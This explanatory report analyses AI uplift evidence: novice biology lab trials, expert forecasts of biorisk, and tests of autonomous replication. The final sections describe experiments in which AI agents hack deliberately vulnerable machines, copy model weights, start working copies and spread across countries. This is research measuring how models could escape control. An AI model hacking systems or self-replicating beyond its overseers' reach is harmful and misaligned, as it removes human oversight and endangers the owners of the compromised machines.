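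Anthropic also tested how far AI could replace specialist knowledge, using a defensive problem about a hypothetical crop disease. All five teams used the model; two had a relevant specialist and three had a general biologist. The specialist teams did slightly better on average, but graders couldn't reliably tell them apart from the general teams, and the best general team beat one specialist team on every measure. With so few teams and no comparison group working without AI, the exercise can't show how much the model contributed. It does suggest that the gap between trained scientists in different fields is easier to close than the gap between a scientist and a beginner.

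In June, Anthropic described its decision that the earlier Mythos 5 had not crossed the higher threshold as "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models, and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In November, it decided that a new model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold either. According to system card passages quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), no report from Anthropic's latest planning exercise scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. However, 13 of the 16 participants in the biology scenario said that without the model they could not have done the task in the 16 hours allowed.

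Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted to know what score would have changed it. This is a fair criticism, because outsiders can't easily check or forecast a threshold that depends on overall judgement. In an outside review of the September decision, MCNAIR noted that, as far as it knew, Anthropic had last added an automated test for the higher threshold in May.

The September expert reviews and planning tasks mostly used a version of the model without its usual safeguards, so they measure the model's ability rather than what a member of the public could obtain from it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. The public gets Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial research can apply for access to Mythos.

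## The 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, AI models were outscoring specialists on written biology tests, but hardly anyone had tested whether beginners could use the models' advice in a laboratory. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran a large trial that summer to find out. Novices with AI completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than novices with only the internet. But very few people in either group completed it, so the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit.

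### How the trial worked

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people from the Boston area. None had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on laboratory experience, but about 81 percent were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so they were not a cross-section of the public. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks with low-risk materials. Together, the tasks model a viral reverse genetics workflow, which means making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a person completed all three tasks in the core sequence.

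An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 used the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group, and nobody received instruction in the laboratory work. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally stop dangerous requests.

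The researchers registered the main outcome before the participants started and the analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. With five tasks and many ways to measure progress, they could otherwise have searched the data until they found a difference that arose by chance. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Twenty-five people dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the researchers counted them in the main analysis as not having completed the sequence.

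The main outcome falls short of end-to-end success, although METR and Active Site both describe it that way. Participants did the tasks separately and did not have to carry the product of one into the next. They also had a fully equipped laboratory and did not need to obtain any materials. A real project would require linking the tasks and obtaining equipment and materials, so its completion rate would probably be lower. But a real attacker might have more than eight weeks and could ask other people for help, which the trial did not allow.

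### Four completions with AI, five without

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which tests only whether AI raised the success rate, and found a P value of 0.759. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76 percent of the time.

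A coin-toss calculation gives almost the same figure. If AI made no difference, each of the nine people who succeeded was about equally likely to have been in either group. Nine coin tosses produce four or more heads 75 percent of the time, seven or more 9 percent of the time, and eight or more 2 percent of the time. The AI group would therefore have needed at least eight of the nine completions to pass the usual 5 percent test, so even a split of seven to two would not have counted as a significant difference.

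The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, here 0.79. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half. If the true rate without AI was 6.6 percent, the upper end of the interval corresponds to about 17 percent with AI. The AI group's slightly lower success rate means almost nothing, because one more completion in that group would have made the two rates nearly equal and two more would have put it ahead.

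The trial was inconclusive because the tasks were much harder for novices than the researchers had expected. A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect is real. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, in which case about 75 people per group would have given them 90 percent power. Using the success rate they observed in the internet group, they calculated a power of about 36 percent if AI doubled the odds of success (a success rate of about 12 percent) and 73 percent if it tripled them (about 17 percent).

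By the standard formula, detecting a doubling of the odds with 90 percent power would take roughly 450 people in each group, six times as many as took part.

Nine completions are still enough to rule out high success rates. A 95 percent interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about 2 to 13 percent, so mid-2025 models clearly did not enable even a quarter of novices to complete the sequence in eight weeks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster had expected 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without. The 27 percent forecast is far outside the interval. But the trial does not rule out the expected relative benefit, because the interval for the risk ratio includes both the forecasters' ratio of 2.25 and the ratio of 2.15 in the researchers' own plan.

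The low success rate is the important result for judging whether a typical novice could do the work with AI, and it is reassuring. The trial is much less reassuring about the expected number of completed attempts. The ratio matters there, because doubling the chance of success doubles the expected number even when the chance is small.

AI probably raised the odds of success less in the laboratory than in written planning. In AISI's study of written plans, AI multiplied the odds of success by 4.7, and the interval around that estimate started at 2.8. In Active Site's trial, the interval for the core sequence ended at an odds ratio of about 3. The comparison is uncertain because the two intervals overlap slightly and the studies used different tasks.

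### Progress on the intermediate steps

Success rates were higher with AI on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in cell culture, which was part of the core sequence. The differences on the other four tasks were at most about six percentage points.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
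| Cell culture, people who met the attendance requirement | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier. The last row of the table looks like the strongest evidence of a benefit, but it excludes people who dropped out, who may have differed between the groups. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks in two sets of participants, so getting one P value below 0.05 by chance would not be very surprising. Together with the earlier completion, the result makes some benefit in cell culture likely but does not prove it.

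AI seems to have helped most with cell culture, which was not the bottleneck, so the benefit could do little for the sequence as a whole. Novices without AI already succeeded at cell culture 55 percent of the time, so even a perfect success rate could have multiplied their chance of completing the sequence by at most 1.8. The improvement that Hong and colleagues observed would multiply it by about 1.24, or roughly one extra completion in a group of 77.

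The trial also shows that treating stages as independent can make estimates too low. Multiplying each group's success rates at the three core tasks gives about 2 percent with AI and 1 percent without, but the actual completion rates were about 5 percent with AI and 7 percent without. They were higher partly because some tasks were open only to people who had completed an earlier one, and partly because the same few people tended to succeed at everything.

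Because completions were rare, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the model gave a ratio of 1.32, although the raw ratio was 0.79. The modelled ratio is higher because the model treats AI's effects on different tasks as related, so results on the easier tasks influence the estimates for the harder ones. This is a sensible way to use scarce data, but the estimate will be too high if AI helps with easy tasks and not with hard ones. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing the results.

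In a further model of how far each person got within a task, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task. These are probabilities of any benefit, however small. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, but the steps aren't independent. Anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so a few extra people who start well can keep a group ahead all the way through.

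This kind of progress could be an early warning, because some of the people who got further might have finished with more time. If a later model removed the remaining obstacle, completions could rise suddenly, as they did on AISI's simulated network The Last Ones.

Suppose that 40 percent of people with AI and 30 percent of those without it reach the last step, and that a tenth of those who reach it in each group pass it. The completion rates are then 4 and 3 percent, a difference that a trial of this size would almost never detect. If a new model lets half of the people with AI who reach the last step pass it, their completion rate rises to 20 percent while the other group's stays at 3. Nearly all of the change in this example comes from the new ability at the last step. The AI group's earlier lead in reaching that step contributes a factor of only 1.3, and it gives no information about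 whether or when the new ability will arrive.

There are also less worrying explanations for the lead. AI may have only helped people start sooner, in which case the others might have caught up after eight weeks. Or the last steps may depend on a skill that advice doesn't supply. The AI group was behind at only one step, the final completion of a task, which fits this explanation, but the difference was too small to be strong evidence. Intermediate progress is a good reason to repeat the trial with newer models, but it doesn't help much in predicting the result.

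### Old models and inexperienced users

The most obvious objection to the trial is that its models are out of date. It began in June 2025 with models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available to participants only in the seventh week, and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the end. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the laboratory work ended.

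In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans gave this objection some empirical support in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Their team, from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, examined participants' conversations with the models. They concluded that mid-2025 models made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and that the older models handled poorly written questions much less well. They expect that future trials could find more uplift.

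This weakens a popular reading of the trial, that the novices failed because they lacked hands-on skill and that better advice would not have helped them. Some of the failures may have been due to bad advice, which developers can fix without laboratory work. But the analysis of old conversations can't show that the same people would have succeeded with better advice. They might have made another mistake later, and testing that would require new participants.

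A related objection is that participants had limited skill with AI. They received only four hours of training, and some hardly used the models, while others processed up to 1.4 million tokens. In an essay for METR, Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, pointed out that such a trial measures both what a model can do and how well people can use it. Many participants may have been slow to learn. Outside developers can also take months to build tools that make a new model more useful, so a trial conducted soon after a model's release may underestimate what the model will eventually add.

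Participants in the trial who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. This isn't conclusive, because participants chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide a real benefit. The estimate was also too imprecise to rule out heavier users having more than twice the odds of success.

Over the eight weeks, people who had AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the change to the models' limitations rather than the difficulty of the tasks. The result is a reason not to rely on surveys of how useful people expect AI to be.

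### Novices or experts?

Some critics think novices are the wrong people to study. A trained biologist knows what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so experts should benefit from a better model before beginners do. If so, a trial with novices would reveal the danger only after the same model had already been helping more capable people. Past attackers have also had training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to produce biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with scientific degrees, and the FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a US Army biodefence researcher.

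The best argument for studying novices is that there are so many of them. If novices outnumber specialists by a thousand to one and members of both groups are equally likely to want to cause harm, a specialist would need a thousand times a novice's chance of success for the two groups to produce the same expected number of completed attempts. A specialist's chance could easily be that much higher when a novice's chance of completing a whole project is close to zero. The argument becomes important once AI raises novices' chances well above zero, and a trial like Active Site's can help to show whether that has happened.

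Experts would not necessarily show a large benefit either. They already know much of what AI supplies, and a trial that records only success or failure could miss the benefit of a model that lets a specialist finish in half the time. In Active Site's trial, prior biology experience did not significantly change how much AI helped with cell culture, but no participant had much experience, so the result doesn't settle how much experts would benefit.

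Righetti argues that researchers should begin pilot studies of expert uplift now, because they will be much harder to run. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, success at new research is harder to define than success at an established task, and the work needs closer oversight. Experts also differ from one another far more than beginners do, so one group in a small trial could easily end up with a stronger team. One remedy is to have each expert do two comparable tasks, one with AI and one without, and compare that person's two results.

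Experts are likely to be the first to turn a new capability into results, so testing them seems right for forecasting when that will happen. The trial with novices was still worth running, because before 2025 specialists disagreed widely about how well untrained people could do this work with only the internet. Active Site's control group provided a first measurement. Novices did worse than expected at the core sequence and much better than expected at cell culture, which many had thought would depend on learning from a mentor.

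### Trials and release schedules

A trial of this kind takes too long to inform the release decision for the model it tests. A company often has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deciding whether to release it. Setting up Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year, and the participants then needed eight weeks for the laboratory work. Righetti counted four new frontier models in those eight weeks.

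Money was a smaller obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million Righetti gives for LAB-Bench, a written test of biology research skills. Most of the costs are fixed, so testing several models at once adds little to the total. Righetti thinks people who can organise such trials are scarcer than money, and proposes running a trial about every six months. Companies would keep using quick written tests for each release, and would use the trials to judge how far to trust those tests.

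That proposal works only for decisions that a company can reverse. If a trial finds a serious problem in a model that runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can tighten its safeguards, and a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Righetti also wants developers to build and test safeguards before a trial demonstrates the need for them, because building them takes months as well. This is sensible because the 2025 trial could exclude so little that a company waiting for a statistically significant result could have waited while the risk doubled.

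### The Los Alamos pilot and a possible repeat

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology attempted a common but complex procedure over about three days. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had the internet alone. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it.

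If AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who were stuck, which makes it harder to tell what the AI contributed. The pilot is no evidence that uplift grew after Active Site's trial. The paper appeared in December 2025, several months after that trial ended, but o1 was older than the trial's leading models.

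The trial was mainly valuable for what it taught the researchers about designing such studies. Romero-Severson and colleagues found that their task was too easy to be informative, because people without AI could mostly complete it with some help. Active Site's task was too hard. A good task is hard enough that few people can complete it without AI, but not so hard that hardly anyone can complete it with AI. Researchers can't know whether a task meets both conditions until they have tried it on a fair number of novices.

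Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and argue that uplift studies should give up on statistical significance. They say that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that a detailed record of what happened at each stage would be more useful. Such a record can show how AI helps or misleads people, as the later analysis of Active Site's transcripts does. But because people differ, studies need to randomly assign large numbers of them to work with or without AI. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much of the success was due to AI.

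Active Site intends to repeat its trial as models improve. Righetti gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would matter for policy. If 6.6 percent of participants succeeded without AI, a second trial of the same size would have roughly an 85 percent chance of detecting a gain that large. But after seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected a success rate with AI of only 7 percent if the trial were repeated in 2026. Two groups of about 76 people are far too small to distinguish that from no effect.

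## What forecasters expected in biology and what happened

Most people who tried to predict Active Site's result expected AI to help novices in the laboratory much more than it did. An earlier panel expected AI to need at least five more years to match top specialists on a virology test, but AI did so within months. These two surveys are only weak evidence that forecasters generally underestimate AI on written tests and overestimate its help in the laboratory.

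### The virology test

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* presented the views of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59 percent had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. According to TIME, they gave these views between December 2024 and February 2025.

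The median forecast was that AI would first beat the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test some time after 2030. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes this test as 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems, developed with 57 virologists. The Forecasting Research Institute, working with SecureBio, found that by April 2025 OpenAI's o3 could match a group of top-performing virologists.

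The superforecasters did no better than the experts on this question. Both groups also expected most of the other AI capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040. The institute thinks AI had probably reached a second capability, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats, by July 2025.

The forecasters may have lacked some useful evidence. AISI reported in December 2025 that a model had first beaten its experts at troubleshooting in mid-2024, months before the survey began. AISI used a different test, and beating the average expert is easier than beating the best of five teams. But a forecaster who knew about the result would have had good reason to doubt that the harder standard was more than five years away.

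### A fivefold rise in risk, on one condition

The same participants estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent on the assumption that AI had matched the top virology team by early 2026.

These two figures imply a third. If p is the probability that AI reaches this level by early 2026, and r is the risk if it doesn't, then a consistent forecaster must satisfy

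0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × r

Since r can't be negative, p can be at most 20 percent, so the experts evidently thought early success was unlikely. A consistent expert who learned that it had happened should have raised their estimate from 0.3 to 1.5 percent. TIME drew roughly that conclusion, reporting that recent AI developments could have made human-caused pandemics five times more likely than a year before.

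The second survey suggests that forecasters did not make this revision. It took place at least six months after the first, when AI had already reached the level in question, and the median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3 percent. The two medians aren't fully comparable, because the mix of participants differed. But the second survey's broader definition of an outbreak, which also counted events causing $1 trillion in damage, should have raised the estimate.

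One possible explanation is that forecasters who expect a capability after 2030, when asked to imagine it in 2026, also imagine AI in general moving much faster than expected, and may raise their risk estimate for that reason. Another is that a test looks less important once AI has passed it and no disaster has followed. Either way, a conditional forecast is a poor guide to what people will believe when the condition comes true.

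Oddly, the median expert gave a lower risk if AI enabled half of all non-experts to produce a known virus (1.25 percent) than if AI achieved a high test score (1.5 percent), even though a test score is only indirect evidence that AI could help people in this way. The gap is small and could easily be noise, but it suggests that in early 2025 experts treated success on the test as nearly equivalent to success in the laboratory. Active Site's trial later examined that assumption.

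The experts' median forecast fell from 1.25 percent in that scenario to 0.4 percent if AI companies protected their models against attempts to get round safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The experts therefore saw obtaining materials as a barrier that policy could strengthen even if AI removed the knowledge barrier.

Nobody can check these risk estimates directly. The chance of getting through 2028 without such an epidemic is 99.7 percent if the true annual risk is 0.3 percent, and 98.5 percent if it is 1.5 percent. Even ten years without one would be unsurprising, with probabilities of about 97 and 86 percent respectively.

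### Predicting the laboratory trial

Active Site's trial let researchers check forecasts soon after collecting them. The nonprofit approached the institute in August 2025, while the trial was under way. Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts what share of novices in each trial group would complete all three core tasks.

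| | Internet only | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.3 |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8 |

Superforecasters' median forecasts were less than two percentage points too high for the internet group and about 11 points too high for the AI group. Virologists, who knew the work best, made the largest errors, with medians 23 and 35 points too high. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

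Virologists, however, expected AI to multiply the success rate by about 1.3 (last column), the smallest effect of any forecast in the table and very close to the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues later estimated with their statistical model. The virologists' error was mostly in predicting how well untrained people would do without AI. They may have forgotten how hard the work was to learn, though the survey data aren't enough to confirm that. Superforecasters were clearly better at predicting how many novices would succeed, but the trial is much weaker evidence that they better understood what AI adds.

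The groups were also small. Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between superforecasters and the two expert groups combined. When they repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the three groups kept the same order in just over 75 percent of the samples, which leaves considerable room for chance.

The list of the best forecasters is stronger evidence that the virologists were less accurate. Across 12 questions about the trial, the most accurate fifth of the 77 forecasters consisted of ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, the top 15 would include no virologists only about 1.5 percent of the time. However, the researchers chose the one-fifth cut-off after trying others, so this figure somewhat overstates the evidence.

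Superforecasters may also have benefited from a habit of giving low numbers. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, they mostly gave lower estimates of catastrophic biological risk than specialists did. A person who tends to guess low will look skilled whenever the true figure is low, as it was in the trial. The virology test is a useful comparison because change came fast there, and superforecasters failed to predict it, as did everyone else.

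*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, leaves open whether superforecasters can judge how much an AI capability helps at a specific stage of an attack. The trial is one of the few direct tests of this in biology, and its results favor superforecasters, with qualifications. A sensible panel would include both superforecasters and experts, and would ask separately how well people do without AI and how much AI changes that, since an expert can be badly wrong about one and nearly right about the other.

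### How views changed

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of outbreak risk in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. This modest change seems reasonable, because the trial covered only part of one route to an outbreak, and the definition of an outbreak included accidental releases from laboratories, which have little to do with novices using AI.

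The forecasters also considered what they would think if a repeat of the trial in 2026 found a bigger effect. If 25 percent of people succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, a fivefold uplift, the median risk rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent, or slightly more than double. If half of the participants succeeded, it was 1.3 percent. A straight line fits these answers well:

outbreak risk ≈ 0.2% + 0.02 × success rate

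With success rates of 5, 25 and 50 percent, the formula gives risks of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.2 percent. On this reading, forecasters attributed about 0.2 percentage points of the risk to causes that don't depend on novices' laboratory skill, such as accidents, and expected the rest to grow in proportion to that skill. That would explain why a fivefold uplift only roughly doubled the total. The formula summarises three medians rather than any forecaster's reasoning, but it is close to a model in which the expected number of completed attempts rises in proportion to the chance of success.

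Before the results, the middle half of the risk estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. In the second round, the estimates for the hypothetical trials fell within a much narrower range. Parry and colleagues take this as a sign that the evidence built consensus. It may have, but the forecasters had also seen one another's predictions, and people often move towards a group's view when they learn what it is. The study design can't separate the two influences, and the forecasters could still be wrong even if they agree.

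Recording the predictions in advance was valuable whatever caused the convergence. In the essay for METR, Righetti called the forecasts a very useful reference point for interpreting the trial. Without them, people who already doubted AI's usefulness in the laboratory could have said the result was obvious, and anyone judging how surprising it was would have had to rely on memory.

### Too low on tests, too high at the bench?

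One simple reading of the two surveys is that forecasters underestimate how fast AI learns to answer questions and overestimate how much the answers help someone doing laboratory work. Other research makes this reading plausible. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the laboratory results with those of Zhang and colleagues' novices and suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work.

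However, the first survey's results could only show capabilities arriving earlier than forecast, because the institute published them about five months after the survey closed, too soon for any capability to be late. Some of the survey's 13 scenarios involving AI capabilities may still arrive after the predicted dates. Even good forecasters will see a few early arrivals among that many. If each of 13 capabilities had an independent 5 percent chance of arriving almost at once, two or more would do so about one time in seven. The chance would be higher if they tend to arrive together, as capabilities that depend on the same models probably do. The forecast for the virology test was still badly wrong, but one or two early arrivals aren't enough to establish how far off the forecasts were overall.

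The trial's success rates were so close to zero that forecasters had far more room to guess too high than too low. The evidence that they guessed too high also depends on how one measures AI's help. In percentage points, a 95 percent interval for the actual difference runs from about 10 in favour of the internet group to 7 in favour of the AI group, so the full panel's expected gain of 15 points was clearly too high. As a ratio, though, the panel's forecast of 2.3 is within the trial's margin of error, so forecasters may not have overestimated how much AI multiplies a novice's chances.

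Novices without AI did better at cell culture than forecasters expected. The overestimate therefore applies to completing the whole sequence, and it may come from underestimating how quickly failures accumulate over several hard tasks.

The largest problem is that the surveys differ in more than the setting. The virology question was about an AI model working alone, while the laboratory question was about a person using one. In RAND's 2025 cyber study, people with chatbots struggled even though all the work was done on computers. Users can therefore do worse than a model's score suggests even when the task involves no physical work. Forecasters may be overrating how well people use AI rather than how well AI advice transfers to a laboratory.

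An analysis of the trial's transcripts by Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND supports the same conclusion. In one of the core tasks, participants had to make a choice on a computer before starting the hands-on work. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for that task, only 29 took an approach to the bench that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The other 31 ran into trouble before manual skill could decide the outcome, partly because the models gave wrong advice. Forecasters' apparent overestimate of how much AI would help at the bench was therefore partly an overestimate of how well 2025 models would handle a computer task.

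A cleaner test would ask forecasters to predict how well AI alone and novices with AI would do on related written and physical tasks. The results would show whether forecasters' errors depend on whether the task is written or physical, as the simple story holds, or on whether a person is using the AI. The two surveys cover only two of these four combinations, so they can't distinguish the two explanations.

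After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters gave a median prediction that 7 percent of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 6 to 7.5 percent. In a group of 77 people, only a result of exactly five completions would fall inside that range, and even if the true success rate were 7 percent, this would happen less than a fifth of the time. The forecasters therefore agreed on a much narrower range than a trial of that size could measure.

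Those forecasts also came before the transcript analysis, which found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. A much higher success rate would mean that the panel first trusted test scores too much and then gave too much weight to one disappointing result. New test scores will be less useful for predicting such a rate, because *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the tasks in these tests no longer distinguish between models. The recent gains are concentrated in the hardest tasks, which researchers consider relevant to real risks but have rarely compared with what people achieve in a laboratory.

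## Autonomous replication: from component tests to a demonstration

Autonomous replication needs no laboratory, so researchers can test most of it on computers. In 2025 AISI tested the stages separately and found that models were worst at starting copies and keeping them running. By May 2026 an experiment on deliberately vulnerable machines showed that the best model had become good at starting copies. Nobody knows how long such copies would last once people tried to remove them.

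### AISI's component tests

AISI's benchmark for autonomous replication, RepliBench, covers four areas: obtaining a model's weights (the parameters needed to run it), obtaining computing power, starting a copy on the new computers, and keeping that copy running. AISI tracked progress on 11 of the benchmark's 20 tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two leading models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

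The top five models that summer did best at early stages, such as obtaining computing power and money. They struggled to start copies of themselves and to keep access to the machines those copies ran on. A forecaster looking for the bottleneck would have chosen those two later stages.

At the time, AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Its tasks were simplified, and in a real attempt a model would have to complete several actions in a row without being noticed.

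The 60 percent figure is also an average, so it barely constrains the chance of completing the whole chain. Suppose each of the four areas had one task. A model that passed each task 60 percent of the time, independently, would complete all four in 13 percent of its attempts. If its successes on every task fell in the same 60 percent of attempts, it would complete all four 60 percent of the time. A model with scores of 100, 100, 40 and 0 percent would have the same average but never complete the chain.

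### What passing or failing a component proves

The hardest unavoidable stage limits the whole chain, so consistent failure at any necessary stage is evidence that a model can't replicate autonomously. Passing a separate test of every stage is much weaker evidence that it can, because the model may still fail to complete them all in a row.

Simplified tasks make this difference larger. A model that can't start a copy on an undefended machine is unlikely to manage it on a defended one, so failing the easy version is good evidence of inability, but passing it is only weak evidence that the model can do the hard version.

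The argument from failure holds only if replication requires the component, which is less certain than it seems. An open-weight model's weights are already public, so obtaining them is no obstacle. Some agents may not need to copy weights at all. *Personality self-replicators* points out that agents built with software such as OpenClaw consist mainly of small text files, around 50 kilobytes in total. Such an agent could spread by copying the files and using a model that somebody else runs. This kind of replication is easier but more fragile, because the model's provider could cut the agent off.

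A weak set-up or too few attempts can also make a model look incapable, while scoring rules that allow repeated attempts can make it look more capable than it is. On the full RepliBench benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent in 15 of 20 task groups, but a task counted as passed if any of ten attempts succeeded. Under that rule, a model with a 7 percent chance of success per attempt would pass about half the time. At 7 percent per stage, it would complete four independent stages about once in 42,000 attempts.

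### Palisade Research's experiment

The nonprofit Palisade Research directly tested several stages in sequence. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a single instruction to break into a named machine, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and start the copy. The researchers planted one easy weakness in each target. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

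Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs (6 percent). Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36 (81 percent). The 95 percent intervals, about 2 to 18 percent and 65 to 90 percent, don't overlap, so chance is very unlikely to explain the improvement. OpenAI's models also improved, though later. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 failed in all 132 of their runs, but GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36.

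The researchers asked the Claude and GPT agents to install Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, rather than copy themselves, because the agents couldn't reach their own weights on company servers (Min, 2026, *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*). The 81 percent therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 can set up another model on a machine it has broken into. To replicate itself, Opus 4.6 would first have to steal its own weights from Anthropic, a stage the experiment left out.

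The copy would also be less capable than the model that made it. The version of Qwen that Opus installed succeeded in 19 percent of its own runs, so the chance that Opus would make a copy and that copy would make another is about 15 percent. Air and colleagues included the closed models mainly to estimate what open-weight models might do as they catch up, and the result is more useful for that than as evidence that Claude could escape.

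Qwen models did copy themselves. The most successful, Qwen3.6-27B, did so in 16 of 48 runs (33 percent) and is small enough to run on a single high-end graphics processor. In a separate demonstration, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. The researchers stopped it after three copies. If each copy had a 33 percent chance of success, three in a row would happen about once in 27 attempts, so the demonstration shows that such a chain is possible but not how often one would succeed.

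All of these rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Some models refused often. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, and counting those as failures would cut its success rate from 33 to 15 percent. Opus 4.6 refused in only 4 of 40. Excluding refusals is right for measuring ability, but the resulting rates overstate how often the models would do the task for someone who just asked.

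### How the obstacle moved

Air and colleagues also recorded how far each run got. The table gives the share of runs that reached each point, again without refusals.

| | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took control of the target | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Copied the weights | 22% | 86% | 97% |
| Started the copy | 11% | 70% | 94% |
| Copy answered requests | 6% | 16% | 81% |

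Opus 4 took control of the target every time but usually failed to copy the weights, which agrees with AISI's finding that models of mid-2025 struggled with the later stages. GPT-5 also got into the target in 45 of 47 runs but never produced a working copy. Palisade had deliberately made the first stage easy, which weakens this evidence. On a well-protected machine, getting in might have been the hardest step for every model.

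Opus 4.5 largely solved the copying problem, which nearly quadrupled the share of runs that got past it. But its overall success rate rose only from 6 to 16 percent, because the bottleneck moved to the last step, where most of the copies it started never answered a request. Opus 4.6 got past that step in 29 of 34 runs, compared with 6 of 26 for Opus 4.5, which explains most of Opus 4.6's fivefold gain in overall success.

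The Qwen models tended to fail at different steps. Qwen3.5-122B, the larger model that Opus had installed, failed in half of its promising runs at the step where one agent was supposed to hand the work to another. Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the handoff to agents running out of working memory or transfers taking too long, and they had not tuned the software for any particular model. Better software might therefore raise the success rate without a better model. Qwen3.6-27B nearly always completed the handoff but failed to take control of the target in 20 of its 48 runs.

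Even a stage as specific as copying a model varies in difficulty from test to test. Air and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an open-weight model from 2024 copied itself in 70 percent of attempts when it already had access to the target. Opus 4, a more capable model, copied the weights in only 22 percent of its runs, probably because the earlier task was easier. A forecast that AI will "learn to copy itself" by some date therefore means little unless it describes the test.

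### Weak targets and visible traffic

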